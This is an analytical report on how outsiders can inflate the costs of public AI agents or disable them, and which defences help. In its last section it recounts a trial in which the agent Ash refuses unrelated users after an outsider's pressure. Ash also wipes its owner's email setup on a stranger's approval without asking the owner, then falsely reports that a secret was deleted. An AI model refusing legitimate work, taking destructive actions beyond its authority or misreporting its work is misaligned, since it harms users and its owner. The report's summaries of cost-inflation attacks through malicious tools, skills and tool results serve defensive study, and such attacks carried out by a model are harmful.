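That discount greatly lowers the cost of a long conversation, because each call repeats nearly all the text of the one before. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text in a cache for five minutes, and twice the input price to store it for an hour. Reading from the cache normally costs 10 percent of the input price, but only 2.5 percent on Fable 5.2. The last column of this table assumes that every call comes within five minutes of the previous one and reuses all the earlier text.

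| | Input tokens | At $3 per million | Fable 5.2, no cache | Fable 5.2, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate first messages | 1 million | $3.00 | $8.00 | $0.30 |
| One conversation of 100 calls | 3.475 million | $10.43 | $27.80 | $1.28 |
| One conversation of 200 calls | 11.95 million | $35.85 | $95.60 | $3.46 |

These figures leave out the cost of the model's output. If 400 of the 500 tokens added on each call are the agent's reply, 100 calls produce 40,000 output tokens, which cost $1.60 on Fable 5.2. That is much less than the $27.80 the input costs without caching, but more than the $1.28 it costs with caching. So when caching works well, a sender can raise the bill more by making the agent write long answers than by making it reread old ones.

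Caching works less well for email, because people often take more than five minutes to reply. If every message arrives after the cached text has expired, the agent stores the whole context again each time at $10 per million tokens. The 100-call conversation then costs $34.75 in input, which is more than it would cost without a cache and about 27 times as much as the fast version. If each reply arrives within an hour, the one-hour cache reduces the cost to about $1.64. The owner's bill for the same conversation therefore depends on the cache setting and on when the sender replies.

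Software can also limit the cost by replacing old messages with a summary. Suppose the agent does this after every 50 calls, and each summary is 1,000 tokens long. At $3 per million tokens, 200 calls then cost $13.80 instead of $35.85, plus less than 50 cents for writing the summaries. The cost grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, because the history never exceeds one summary plus 50 calls' worth of text.

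OpenClaw summarises a conversation when it approaches the model's context limit, which may be too late to save much money. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, the example conversation could continue for about 380 calls and cost about $119 before reaching it.

Summaries can also lose something the agent needs. Zhang and colleagues ran 12 tasks with each of two providers to compare keeping old tool results in full, replacing them with short lists of facts, and deleting them. On tasks where the old results were mostly padding, keeping everything cost 21 to 36 percent more than the alternatives. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with the short lists succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other, while agents with deleted results succeeded in only 2 of 12 with each. The sessions were very cheap, and the typical saving was about a hundredth of a cent, but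 the formula implies larger savings in longer conversations.

### What the sender pays

A sender can use a simple program to repeat one question from many addresses at almost no cost per message. If the sender instead uses a language model to write each message, at an illustrative $15 per million output tokens, a 100-token message costs 0.15 cents. The owner of the example agent pays 3 cents for the input and 0.6 cents for a 400-token reply, a total of 3.6 cents, or 24 times what the sender pays. By the hundredth call of one conversation, the owner is paying about 120 times as much as the sender. A sender who wants the messages to follow from the agent's replies must also pay for the model's input tokens to cover those replies, but not the agent's instructions and memory.

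Honest customers also pay nothing to ask a question, and the shop accepts the cost of answering because it hopes to sell them something. This imbalance makes abuse cheap, but the shop can't use it to tell abusers from customers.

The number of messages needed to cause a given loss follows from the same sum. Let L be the loss and p the price of one input token. With separate first messages, and leaving out the cost of replies, the number is

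L ÷ (p × P)

With one continuing conversation, the number of calls is

N = [√((P − T/2)² + 2TL/p) − (P − T/2)] ÷ T

At $3 per million, a loss of $100 takes 3,334 separate first messages or a single conversation of 347 calls.

The shop in the earlier example would do better to switch off its agent once outsiders added more than $300 a month to its bill. Ten thousand television viewers asking one question each, at 3 cents a question, would add $300. One person could add the same amount in about 1,030 calls by holding three long conversations, starting a new one whenever the context was full.

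The agent's speed limits how fast strangers can spend its owner's money. An agent that takes 30 seconds over each message and handles one at a time can spend at most $3.60 an hour on first messages, or about $86 a day. Handling eight sessions in parallel protects the owner from a long queue, as the earlier calculations showed, but raises the limit to about $691 a day.

### Experiments on raising the cost

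A sender can raise the cost above these figures by making the agent take more steps, write more or keep more text in its context. Five studies from 2026 measured how far an attacker can increase these quantities. In all five, the attacker controls something such as one of the agent's tools or skills, rather than an email address.

Several of the tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to outside services. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed the text that ordinary MCP tools show to the model, so that a tool withheld its answer until the agent had completed several steps, each requiring the model to write a long, useless entry. An automated search then improved the wording. They tested six models in a simulated agent on requests that normally needed one tool.

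Mistral Large had the largest increase, from an average of 87 output tokens per request to 57,255, a factor of 658. The agents still completed between 76 and 96 percent of the requests while behaving as the attacker wanted, so someone who checked only the final answers would usually not have noticed the attack. It also slowed other people's normal work on the same server to about half its usual speed.

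Dong, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried a similar method on a working copy of OpenClaw that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They installed a malicious skill for fetching BBC headlines that made the agent run a series of pointless checks before it could get them. In the March 2026 version of the study, a normal request used about 28,000 tokens of context and an attacked one about 190,000, roughly seven times as many. They report a factor of about six for a milder attack, but their token counts, 125,000 against 28,000, give about 4.5.

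These factors are far below 658 partly because the researchers asked for shorter entries. Another reason is that the model, after making mistakes in a long list of numbers, wrote a one-line program to produce the list, which took far fewer tokens than writing it out. A simulated agent that could use only the malicious tool could not have done this.

With a more demanding version of the skill, the model failed to get the headlines. It treated the skill as faulty, tried several other methods, and stopped after more than 11 minutes. The user still paid for about 249,000 tokens, nearly nine times the normal amount and more than any successful attack used.

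An attacker can also raise the cost through steps that each look normal. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 tools to an agent's existing set. Each contained a reasonable-sounding instruction, such as to make another check or a further improvement, and then directed the agent to another tool, so that it went round in circles. In Qwen-Code, a coding agent, the extra tools multiplied total token use by 5.5 to 142.4, depending on the model. The largest increase was with MiniMax-M2, from 45,900 tokens to 6.5 million, and its average running time rose from 82 seconds to nearly 38 minutes. In a simpler general-purpose agent, token use rose by a factor of at most 14.59.

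The same tools sometimes only increased the bill and sometimes stopped the agent from doing its job. On a set of hard science questions, most models in the general-purpose agent kept nearly their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On short programming problems, three models that normally solved 30 to 41 percent solved fewer than 10 percent. On the user-centred view, the programming result is much closer to a denial of service than the science result.

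In *SKILLBLOAT*, Zheng and Chen (2026) had a language model rewrite 50 real skills for coding agents so that they demanded extra checks, reports and retries. They tried 15 kinds of attack on each skill, then refined the most effective one over five rounds. The most effective version for each task used, on average, 5.42 to 10.15 times as many tokens as the original skill, depending on the agent and model. The highest multiple for a single task was 75.86.

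In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to sort the entries in a meditation log into four categories. With the original skill, it ran three commands and used 38,410 tokens, at a cost of $0.21. With the malicious one, it ran 28 commands, made ten file edits and used just over a million tokens, at a cost of $5.41. Zheng and Chen calculated these costs at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, only about 14,000 of the million tokens can have been output, so nearly all the money went on input.

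Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker control of the results from a tool that the agent's owner had already approved. The results contained padding and encouraged the agent to request more. The researchers recorded 243 sessions across six model families with their test system, DoW-Bench. In the most extreme session, the model read 14,293 times as many tokens in total as on its first call. Yet among the 69 attack sessions they could price, the most expensive cost $3.404 and the median was about 72 cents. The most expensive of nine normal sessions cost 2.5 cents, though on a different task.

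### Why the largest factor is not the largest bill

The five studies divide different quantities by different baselines:

| Study | What the attacker controls | What the factor compares | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server | Output tokens per request, attacked and normal | 66 to 658 |
| Lee and colleagues | 14 added tools | All tokens per task, attacked and normal | 5.5 to 142.4 in the coding agent |
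| Dong and colleagues | A skill | Context used in a session, attacked and normal | About 6 to 7, and 9 in a failed run |
| Zheng and Chen | A skill | All tokens per task, best attack and normal | 5.42 to 10.15 on average, 75.86 at most |
| Zhang and colleagues | A tool's results | All input in a session and input on its first call | Up to 14,293 |

The factor of 14,293 is the least comparable because it compares two numbers from the same attacked session. In any session with several calls, the agent reads more in total than on the first call, even without an attack. Normal GPT-4o sessions in the same study had a median factor of about 36.

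A very short first call also makes this factor larger. If the first call were 80 tokens long, a factor of 14,293 would mean about 1.14 million tokens, which cost $3.43 at $3 per million. An OpenClaw agent that started with 10,000 tokens and went on to read the same 1.14 million would have a factor of only 114, but its owner would pay the same $3.43.

Even within one study, a model whose output grows by a larger factor can write fewer tokens. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the model with the smallest factor, 66, normally wrote 1,298 tokens per request and wrote 85,037 under attack. Mistral Large's factor was 658, but it wrote 57,255 tokens under attack. At Fable 5.2's output price, the 85,037 tokens would cost $3.40 and the 57,255 would cost $2.29.

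In Lee and colleagues' results, the attack multiplied GLM-4.6's token use by 101 and MiniMax-M2's by 142, but GLM-4.6 still used more than five times as many tokens, 33.8 million in total. If all those tokens were uncached input at $3 per million, the task would cost about $101, compared with about $20 for MiniMax-M2. GLM-4.6's multiplier is lower because it already used many more tokens without the attack.

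Averages can also give too much weight to cheap tasks. With GPT-5.5, Zheng and Chen found an average factor of six across their 50 tasks, but the total cost rose only about 3.5-fold, from $133.34 to $464.31, so the factors must have been lower on the tasks that were already expensive. An owner estimating next month's bill needs the increase in total cost. The averages also reflect the best of about twenty attempts at each task, so an attacker who wrote one malicious skill and never tested it would probably achieve less.

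Some of the largest factors depend on the computing limit the researchers set. Several runs in the study by Lee and colleagues ended only because they reached that limit, so a lower limit would have given a smaller factor, and a higher one might have given a larger factor. An owner learns more from the amount spent before something stops the agent than from the factor.

### What someone with only messages can do

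A person who emails an agent can't normally install a skill or rewrite a tool's description. The model tends to treat skills and tool descriptions as part of its instructions. Dong and colleagues point out that OpenClaw adds the instructions of every enabled skill to each model call, with the same standing as the platform's own. An email affects only the session it belongs to, unless the agent saves something from it. The model may also be less likely to follow an email's instructions, as in the older Gmail test described earlier.

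A stranger can still get some control over tool results. If the agent opens a link in a stranger's email, the stranger may have written the linked page, which can be long or suggest further pages to read. This resembles the attack that Zhang and colleagues tested, but they assumed that the agent would call the attacker's tool as part of a legitimate task and did not estimate how often that happens. Dong and colleagues mention that a web page might persuade an agent to write and install a malicious skill itself, but they installed the skill directly in their experiment.

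An agent that answers everyone also treats many strangers' messages as requests, which puts a stranger in a position closer to an ordinary user's. *Sponge Tool Attack*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, describes a way to make tool-using agents less efficient by rewriting the request, without changing the model or its tools. The short prompts in the ThinkTrap experiments needed no access to tools. A prompt that produced 4,000 tokens of output would cost the agent's owner 16 cents at Fable 5.2's prices, plus the cost of whatever the agent had to read.

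The live trial by Shapira and colleagues is the closest evidence for an agent reached by ordinary messages, and the costs in it were small. Even if all of the roughly 60,000 tokens in the two agents' conversation were billed as output at $15 per million, they would cost 90 cents. Rereading the conversation may have made the real cost several times higher.

The large factors in the other studies therefore don't carry over directly, but costs build up in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that sessions with more calls tended to have much higher factors. When they fixed the number of calls at four, three of their attacks raised the cost by at most 31 percent, and with one provider, one of them cost less than the normal session. Padding alone did little in such a short exchange. An attacker has to keep the agent working, and can do so by continuing to write or by asking for a job that takes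 many steps.

Such a job doesn't need to contain a trick. Suppose a stranger asks the shop's agent to compare one of its jumpers with those of twenty competitors. The agent opens twenty web pages one after another, and each adds 4,000 tokens to the context. With a starting context of 10,000 tokens, the 21 model calls read 1.05 million tokens and cost $3.15 at $3 per million. That is 105 times the cost of a simple question, and close to the most expensive attack session in DoW-Bench. The input for the same request on Fable 5.2 would cost $8.40 without a cache and about $1.09 with one. The request would cost less if the agent opened several pages at once or removed old results from its context.

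A real customer might well send this request, and the shop might be glad to answer it. But 96 such requests in a month would cost more than $300 at the illustrative price, enough to make the agent not worth running. That is about three a day, too few to noticeably delay other senders if the agent keeps each sender in a separate session.

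## Whether rate limits and spending caps protect the owner

An owner can respond to a flood of messages by limiting how fast the agent accepts work or how much money it can spend. Either limit prevents an enormous bill. But if outsiders and the owner share the limit, outsiders can use it up and leave none for the owner.

### Token buckets

Many rate limits use a method called the token bucket. The "tokens" in this name are permits, not units of text. The bucket holds at most B permits and gains r new ones a minute until it is full. Each request takes one permit, and a request that finds the bucket empty has to wait or fail. Starting from a full bucket, the largest number of requests that can get through in t minutes is

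B + r × t

The bucket's capacity, B, limits the size of a burst, and its refill rate, r, limits the long-run rate. With a bucket of 20 permits that gains two a minute, someone who sends 500 messages at once gets 20 answers straight away and then two a minute. At most 140 requests get through in the first hour. Once the flood stops, the bucket is full again within ten minutes.

The method does not distinguish the owner from outsiders. Suppose outsiders make 590 attempts an hour, the owner makes ten, and the software refuses any request that finds the bucket empty. The bucket soon runs out, and after that only 120 of the 600 attempts each hour succeed, so the owner can expect answers to about two of their ten requests.

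Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the company uses token buckets, which refill continuously, and limits requests, input tokens and output tokens separately. Google also limits requests per day on some models, and that quota resets only at midnight Pacific time. A flood of messages in the morning could therefore use up the whole day's requests, whereas a token bucket starts to refill at once.

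All three companies apply these limits to the customer's account. Anthropic sets them per organisation. OpenAI sets them for organisations and for projects within them, but not for individual users. Google sets them per project, so a second access key for the same project adds no capacity. OpenAI also counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit, so retrying doesn't help the owner much.

These limits are also high for an agent that answers email. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's lowest standard limits are 4,000 requests, 500,000 uncached input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. The earlier example agent, with eight parallel runs, can answer 16 messages a minute. If each message needs 10,000 input tokens and a 400-token reply, the agent uses less than a third of the input limit. A flood of messages could therefore keep the agent fully busy without reaching the provider's rate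 limits. Without caching, this would cost about $1.54 a minute, or $92 an hour.

### When a cap ends the owner's service

A spending cap would eventually stop that flood. Anthropic limits customers on its lowest standard tier to $500 a month, which the flood would use up in about five and a half hours. The customer's model calls then fail until the first day of the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit, so a flood on the 2nd could keep the agent from answering for four weeks.

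A cap that the owner sets has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the owner allows $20 a day and each message costs 5 cents. After 400 outside messages the money is spent, and the agent answers nobody, including the owner, until the next day. At 16 messages a minute, a flood that starts at 9:00 reaches the cap at 9:25.

With this limit, as with the monthly cap described earlier, an attack that would have run up the owner's bill caused a loss of access instead. The limit also made the outage easier to cause, because an attacker no longer has to overload anything and can just send 400 short emails each morning.

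The cap limits the bill, but outsiders can still add up to $600 to it in a 30-day month. That is twice the extra cost at which the shop in the earlier example would be better off switching off its agent.

The owner can keep some of the money back. With $10 of the $20 reserved for the owner, outsiders get no more answers after 200 messages, and the owner can still send 200. If C is the cap, R the reserve and m the cost of a message, the number of outside messages the agent will answer is

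(C − R) ÷ m

In the example, outsiders can now add at most $300 in a 30-day month, which is about as much as the shop can afford. But the 201st stranger in a day gets no answer, even if the owner sends nothing that day and $10 goes unspent. An owner could reduce that waste by releasing most of the reserve in the evening.

A reserve also needs a limit on what each run can spend. Comparing a jumper with twenty competitors' jumpers cost $3.15 in the earlier calculation. Three such requests would use $9.45 of the outsiders' $10. If the software then started a fourth because 55 cents remained, that request would take $2.60 from the owner's share.

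### Separate quotas

Anthropic's customers can reserve capacity by dividing their account into workspaces, each with its own limits. In the company's example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one workspace to 30,000. The other workspaces can always use the remaining 10,000, plus whatever the restricted one leaves unused. If a public agent ran in the restricted workspace, its owner's private assistant in another workspace would keep 10,000 tokens a minute, enough for one typical first message. If the owner gave the public agent the full 40,000, a flood would leave nothing for the assistant.

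OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a similar arrangement for money, in which a hard limit on one project stops only that project and a hard limit on the organisation stops them all. The page warns that hard limits "can interrupt production traffic". An owner could therefore put a hard limit on the public agent's project and only an alert on the organisation. These limits are monthly, so an owner who wants a daily reserve has to enforce it in the agent's own software.

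Google's priority service doesn't set capacity aside for the owner. Priority requests have their own limit, normally 0.3 times the standard one, but they also count towards the project's overall limit. If strangers used up the overall limit, paying for priority might not help.

Caps can also take effect late. According to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, Google's spending caps have a delay of about ten minutes, and customers pay for anything they use in that time. At 16 messages a minute and 5 cents each, the example agent would spend $8 in ten minutes. That is tolerable, but a company that runs hundreds of agents on one account could lose far more. PPC Land mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes even after they had deleted every access key.

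### Stopping or refilling

An owner also has to decide what happens when the money runs out. With prepaid credit, requests fail until the customer buys more, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*. Automatic refills prevent this interruption but leave the owner with no real cap. Ten thousand messages at 5 cents each would then cost $500, in 25 refills of $20. Without automatic refills, a $20 balance would limit the loss to $20, but the agent would stop answering until the owner bought more credit.

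An alert leaves the decision to the owner, who can look at the messages before paying for more. This works only if the owner has time to react. If the alert comes when half of the $20 is gone, the owner has twelve and a half minutes before the example agent spends the rest. At three in the morning, the owner will probably see the alert too late.

The length of the budget period also matters. One third-party plug-in for OpenClaw tracks spending over a rolling period, and its sample settings allow $5 an hour. An outage under that rule is short, but a flood that lasted all day could cost $120. Keeping the daily total to $20 would limit spending to about 83 cents an hour, or 16 messages, which an ordinary busy hour might exceed. A token bucket that counts cents handles this better because it can carry unused budget from quiet hours into a busy one.

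The plug-in can also switch to a cheaper model after the agent has spent 80 percent of the budget. If the cheaper model cost a fifth as much, the first $16 of the $20 would pay for 320 messages and the last $4 for another 400, so outsiders would need to send 720 messages instead of 400 to end the day's service. After the switch, the owner would also get the cheaper model's answers, unless the software switched models only for strangers.

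### Limits on each sender

None of these measures stops one stranger from using up everything meant for all strangers. OpenAI advises developers to limit how much each user can do in a day, week or month, and to refuse or manually review users who exceed it. For an agent with 5-cent messages, the protection looks like this:

| Messages allowed per sender per day | Most that one sender can cost | Senders needed to use up $10 | Senders needed to use up $20 |
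|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | $0.25 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | $0.05 | 200 | 400 |

A limit of five messages per address is very effective against one person with one address, such as a student who wants help with every piece of homework, but it is a weak defence against a Sybil attack, in which one person uses many false identities. Here, the attacker can use a program to create addresses. Lowering the limit from five to one raises the number of addresses the attacker needs from 8 to 40 a day to use up each $2 of budget, but it also prevents honest customers from asking a follow-up question.

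An attacker may not need real addresses. Moore (2004) warned in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* that most email carried no proof of who sent it and that return addresses were easy to forge. Someone who forges a customer's address can use up that customer's allowance, and someone who forges the owner's can spend the reserve. Many mail services can now check whether a message came from the domain it names, which makes forgery harder, but anyone who owns a domain can create thousands of genuine addresses under it. A limit per domain would prevent this, but everyone who uses Gmail would then share one allowance.

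Per-person limits work much better where people have to sign in. Anthropic offers companies a gateway, a server between their developers and the model provider, that caps each developer's daily, weekly or monthly spending. The developers normally share one account with the provider, so without such caps one runaway group of agents could spend the company's whole budget. A company-wide cap on this gateway applies to each developer separately, so a cap of $500 a month lets 50 developers spend $25,000 in total. The company can work out that total because it knows how many developers it has, but the owner of a public address doesn't know how many people will write.

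When the database of past spending is unavailable, the gateway by default lets requests through unchecked, so that a database fault does not stop anyone's work. An administrator can instead set the gateway to refuse requests, which guarantees that nobody spends unrecorded money. The right choice depends on whether the company is more worried about an outage or a bill, and the owner of a public agent faces the same choice.

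### Approval and priority

Requiring approval for new senders avoids the problem of counting identities, since a false identity is useless until the owner accepts it. However, a flood can fill the approval queue. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the software ignores new requests while a channel has three pending. Each request lasts an hour, so an outsider with three accounts could keep the queue full with 72 requests a day. The owner can dismiss these requests, but the senders can ask again. Newcomers would find it hard to request approval, though senders the owner has already approved would notice nothing.

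A shop can recognise many customers without approving them individually. Someone asking about a parcel has an order number, and ordinary software can check it before the model reads anything. Orders cost money, so an attacker can't cheaply get thousands of order numbers. The shop could give each order its own allowance of messages and keep a separate, smaller budget for people without one. New customers with questions about stock would still share that smaller budget with the attacker's messages.

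Putting the owner's messages first also helps a great deal with delay. In the earlier queueing example, 100 outside messages an hour raised the owner's average time to an answer to six minutes. Suppose the agent finishes the message it is working on and then always takes the owner's next. The owner's average wait before work starts is

(all arrivals ÷ capacity²) ÷ (1 − owner's arrivals ÷ capacity)

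Consider an agent that can handle 120 messages an hour and receives 110, ten of them from the owner. If the owner's messages go to the front of the queue, they wait an average of 30 seconds and take another 30 seconds to answer, for a total of one minute. The outsiders' average rises only from 6 minutes to 6.5. Even at 130 outside messages an hour, when the outsiders' backlog grows without end, the owner gets an answer in about a minute on average.

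Priority is therefore a simple remedy for delay, provided that no stranger's job runs for hours. An owner can limit the length of outsiders' jobs or keep one of the agent's parallel slots free. But priority doesn't save money. If the flood comes overnight, when the owner has nothing in the queue, the agent works through the strangers' messages and the $20 is spent by morning. The five agencies' tiers of essential and less essential work would have the same weakness if they only set the order of work and reserved no tokens.

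Fair queueing shares the agent's time among senders by keeping a separate queue for each and taking one message from each in turn. Suppose one person has 1,000 messages waiting when nine others send one each, and the agent takes 30 seconds to answer a message. If it answers in order of arrival, the nine wait more than eight hours. With fair queueing, they all get answers within about five minutes.

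That result depends on the 1,000 messages having one sender. If they come from 1,000 addresses, each address gets a turn, and the nine again wait for hours. An owner can make false addresses less useful by dividing turns among groups, such as the owner, recognised customers and unknown senders. Unknown senders then get one turn in three, however many addresses they use, as long as the other groups have messages waiting. Dividing tokens works better than dividing turns, because some requests use far more tokens than others.

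### Older rules for automatic email

Programs answered email automatically long before language models existed, and they caused some of the same trouble. Under RFC 3834, Moore's internet standard for such programs, a program must not "blindly send a response for every message received". The reasons include spam, endless loops between programs, and denial-of-service attacks on the program itself.

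Under the best-known rule on repeated replies, a program that sends "out of office" notices should not send the same notice to the same person more than once in several days. Moore recommends seven days as the default. The rule does not apply to a service that people write to for an automatic answer, such as a shop's agent, because a customer who writes twice in a week expects two answers.

The shop could still use the idea for people who exceed their allowance, by sending each of them one fixed notice a week saying that a person will read their messages later. The notice costs almost nothing because it needs no model call, whereas having an agent write a polite refusal to each extra message would cost nearly as much as answering it.

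Two of the other rules suit AI agents well:

- An automatic reply should carry a hidden label that identifies it as automatic, and programs should not answer messages with such a label. Two agents that both followed this rule could not keep each other talking by email. Checking the label takes no model call. An attacker can leave it off, however, and an owner who wants other people's agents to be able to write would have to relax the rule.
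- A service should not send long replies, of more than a few kilobytes, unless it knows that the person at the return address asked for them. Moore wanted to prevent attackers from forging a victim's address and having the service fill the victim's mailbox. With an AI agent, short replies to unknown senders also save the owner money.

Moore also allows programs that answer on behalf of one person to limit their replies to known correspondents, much as OpenClaw does by default. The standard covers only email, and Moore did not consider instant messaging.

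### Charging the sender

All the remedies so far make the owner refuse or delay something, but another option is to make the sender do some computation for each message. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that anyone who wants to use a shared resource should first do a moderately hard calculation. One of its examples is finding a square root modulo a prime number, which takes many multiplications, though the recipient can check the answer with just one. A person who sends a few emails would barely notice the effort, but someone who sends millions would need a great deal of computing power.

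Hashcash applied this idea to email. The sender's computer runs the recipient's address, the date and a number through a standard hash function, changing the number until the result starts with enough zeros. Requiring 20 binary zeros means about a million tries on average. The recipient can check the result by running the function once.

In *“Proof-of-Work” proves not to work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) estimated how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be to deter spam. They calculated the difficulty that would make spam unprofitable, then the difficulty needed if spammers broke into other people's computers and used them to solve the puzzles. The two estimates were similar. They found that a uniform puzzle hard enough to affect spam would also affect legitimate senders, who have to solve it too. Gardner-Stephen accepts this finding in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW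 Exchange* and proposes giving the puzzle only to senders whose messages look like spam.

The balance is worse for AI agents. A spammer has to send huge numbers of messages to make a profit, so even a small cost per message matters. Someone who wants to use up a $20 budget needs only 400 messages if each one costs the owner 5 cents. If each message required a ten-second puzzle, and a processor rented for 5 cents an hour, all 400 puzzles would take one processor 67 minutes and cost less than 6 cents. To cost the sender 5 cents per message, each puzzle would have to take an hour, and no customer will wait that long to ask about a product. An attacker using stolen computers pays nothing, however long the puzzles take.

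Gardner-Stephen's selective approach reduces the burden on honest senders. A shop could accept each sender's first two messages without a puzzle and require one only after that, or only when the day's budget for strangers was running low. The shop would still have to recognise the flood, which is difficult when each message is an ordinary question from a new address.

Charging real money would work better against an attacker, because a 5-cent fee covers a message that costs the owner 5 cents, however many identities the sender has. x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase released in 2025, lets software pay for a single web request, so it could suit an agent that serves other agents. Ordinary email has no standard way to demand payment before delivery, and a shop that charged people to ask what it sells would lose customers. A deposit refunded after a genuine enquiry would be fairer, but many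 people would not bother to pay one to ask about stock.

### Tests of limits on a single task

Researchers have tested limits mainly against attacks that make one task very expensive. Zheng and Chen took their most effective malicious skill for each of 50 tasks and capped the agent's output at twice the number of tokens it had needed with the original skill. With the cap, the attack raised total token use by only 24 to 39 percent on average, compared with increases of more than five times without it.

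The agents also completed fewer of the attacked tasks, 48 to 68 percent with the limit compared with 80 to 92 percent without it, depending on the agent and model. Claude Code with the model GLM-5 fell the most, from 92 to 48 percent. As with the $20 cap, the limit saved money but made the agents less useful to the user. Every run in this test used a malicious skill, so the test didn't measure how often the same limit would interrupt normal work. An owner would also have trouble copying the limit, since it requires knowing in advance how much each task should take.

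Zhang and colleagues combined four limits, which the agent's software checks before each new model call. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed versions. The moderate version was:

| What the software limits | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | 20,000 tokens in one call and 50,000 in a session |
| Growth of the input from one call to the next | 10,000 tokens, or three times the size of the first call if the growth exceeds 2,000 tokens |
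| Use of tools | Five rounds in a row, three calls in a round and 15 calls in total |
| Cost | 10 cents |

The researchers replayed records of 41 attacks, and all three versions stopped every one. Without the growth limit, the other limits stopped five of the six kinds of attack two to four calls later, after the attacks had used 4 to 15 times as many resources. The growth limit raised false alarms in only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also constructed seven sequences to test the limits, most of them designed to stay below the growth limit. The most expensive cost 10.5 cents before the software stopped it.

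In a separate live test with a Mistral model, the software blocked all ten attack sessions and let all 20 harmless tasks finish. Those tasks had four steps each, fewer than the five rounds of tool use that the moderate version allows. When Zhang and colleagues tried 60 harmless tasks of 8 to 12 steps, the fixed limit on tool use cut off every one at the sixth step. They then relaxed the limit for tasks whose input was not growing abnormally. The relaxed rule interrupted none of the 60, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, the 10-cent spending limit ended seven of the long tasks.

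The cost limit caused more trouble in another test of 24 long jobs. With a fixed limit of 10 cents, the agent completed 13. Nine of the others stopped after nine of their ten stages, so the user had paid for nearly all of the work and got no finished result. When the limit could rise to 13 and then 16 cents as the software verified progress, the agent completed 22. The researchers acknowledge that the larger budget itself may explain the improvement. An owner who sets a limit slightly below what a job needs can waste more money than the limit saves.

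The comparison of twenty jumpers shows how these limits would affect a real customer. At $3 per million input tokens, the agent would have spent 12.6 cents after three model calls. Its next call would contain 22,000 tokens, so the moderate version would stop it after three web pages. That protects the shop from a $3.15 request, but it would stop a keen customer as well as an attacker.

A flood of ordinary questions would pass all four limits. Each of the 400 messages in the $20 example is a separate session that has a small input, uses tools little or not at all, and costs 5 cents. Per-session limits stop one sender from making a job very expensive, but an owner also needs a limit on strangers as a group and some money held in reserve.

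### How common safeguards are

Zhang and colleagues also looked for such limits in publicly available software that connects tools to agents through the MCP standard. They read 95 randomly chosen projects in full. Only 17, or about 18 percent, contained a working safeguard of any of the four kinds. One project limited cost, and none had all four safeguards. Given the sample size, the true share with any safeguard is probably between 12 and 27 percent.

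The audited projects supply tools or carry messages between tools and agents, and a limit on the agent's spending may belong elsewhere, so these figures don't mean that four in five agents are unprotected. When the researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software kit, the maintainers closed the report and replied that the application running the agent should limit what goes back into the model's context. The researchers agree. Their audit could also miss limits that an owner sets when installing the software. Still, an owner who connects such a tool to a public agent shouldn't expect the tool to limit the bill, and has to check that the agent's own software does.

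## When the agent is online but of no use to its owner

Rate limits and spending caps do little against an outsider who can use a single conversation to stop an agent from doing its job. An uptime monitor, a program that regularly checks whether a service responds, won't detect the problem, because the agent is still running.

Shapira and colleagues describe two such cases from their trial of live agents. In both, the outsider only had to talk to the agent, Ash.

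### An agent talked into refusing

Ash had posted on Discord and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about its first week of emailing people. The post named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained in the public Discord channel. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name or the whole list, but Alex dismissed each offer and demanded more. Ash deleted the researchers' names and details from its memory files. It also offered to delete its main memory file, then withdrew that offer as disproportionate. Finally, it agreed to leave the server.

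Ash stayed because only an administrator could remove it, and Alex objected to it answering anyone else in the meantime. Ash then began refusing people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The researchers call this a "self-imposed denial of service".

Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but replied again whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to filter incoming messages or stop processing them, and the researchers argue that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed without that ability. A monitor that treated every reply as a success would have counted each "I'm done responding" message as one.

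Ash had been promising to leave for over an hour. Then its owner, Chris, told Ash that this was its server and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash answered, "Understood. I'll stay."

The case is good evidence that persuasion alone can make an agent withdraw its service. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the researchers don't list the requests that Ash turned away or say whether anyone needed an answer by a certain time. By the user-centred test, other users may have suffered a denial of service, but Chris did not, since Ash obeyed him at once. Agents in the same trial recognised and rejected another attempt at manipulation, so such pressure doesn't always work.

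### An agent that disabled its own email

In the other case, Natalie Shapira, acting as an outsider, asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was. She then asked Ash to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its entire email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and Ash asked her to confirm, which she did, but it never asked Chris, who owned the account.

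The reset left Ash unable to use email because it erased the email setup on Ash's machine. Chris remarked "You broke my toy" and had to reinstall the setup by hand. The reset also did not protect the secret. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but Chris could still see the email on the mail provider's website, and the next day Ash mentioned the secret in a public post.

The mailbox was unaffected, so new emails would presumably have kept arriving without any error message to the senders. Chris mainly talked to Ash on Discord, so he mostly just had an annoying repair to make. If a shop's support agent did the same, customers who wrote by email would get no answers.

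An agent can also fail its users when no outsider is involved. Another agent in the trial, Quinn, gathered material to answer a question about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, but the model provider's system cut off Quinn's answer with an "unknown error". Other people's messages didn't cause the failure, so it was not a denial of service in Gligor's sense.

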